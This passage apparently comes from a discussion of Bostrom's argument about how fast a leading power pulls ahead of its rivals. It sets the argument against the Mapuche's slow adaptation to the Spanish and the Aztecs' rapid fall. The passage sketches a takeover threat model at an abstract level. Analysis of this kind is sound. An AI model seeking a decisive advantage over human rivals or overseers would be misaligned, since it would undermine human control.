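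Bostrom also stresses how quickly the leader pulls ahead, since rivals can copy the methods of a leader that advances slowly. The Mapuche of southern Chile had time to adopt the horse from the Spanish. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for about three centuries. The Aztecs had little more than two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital.
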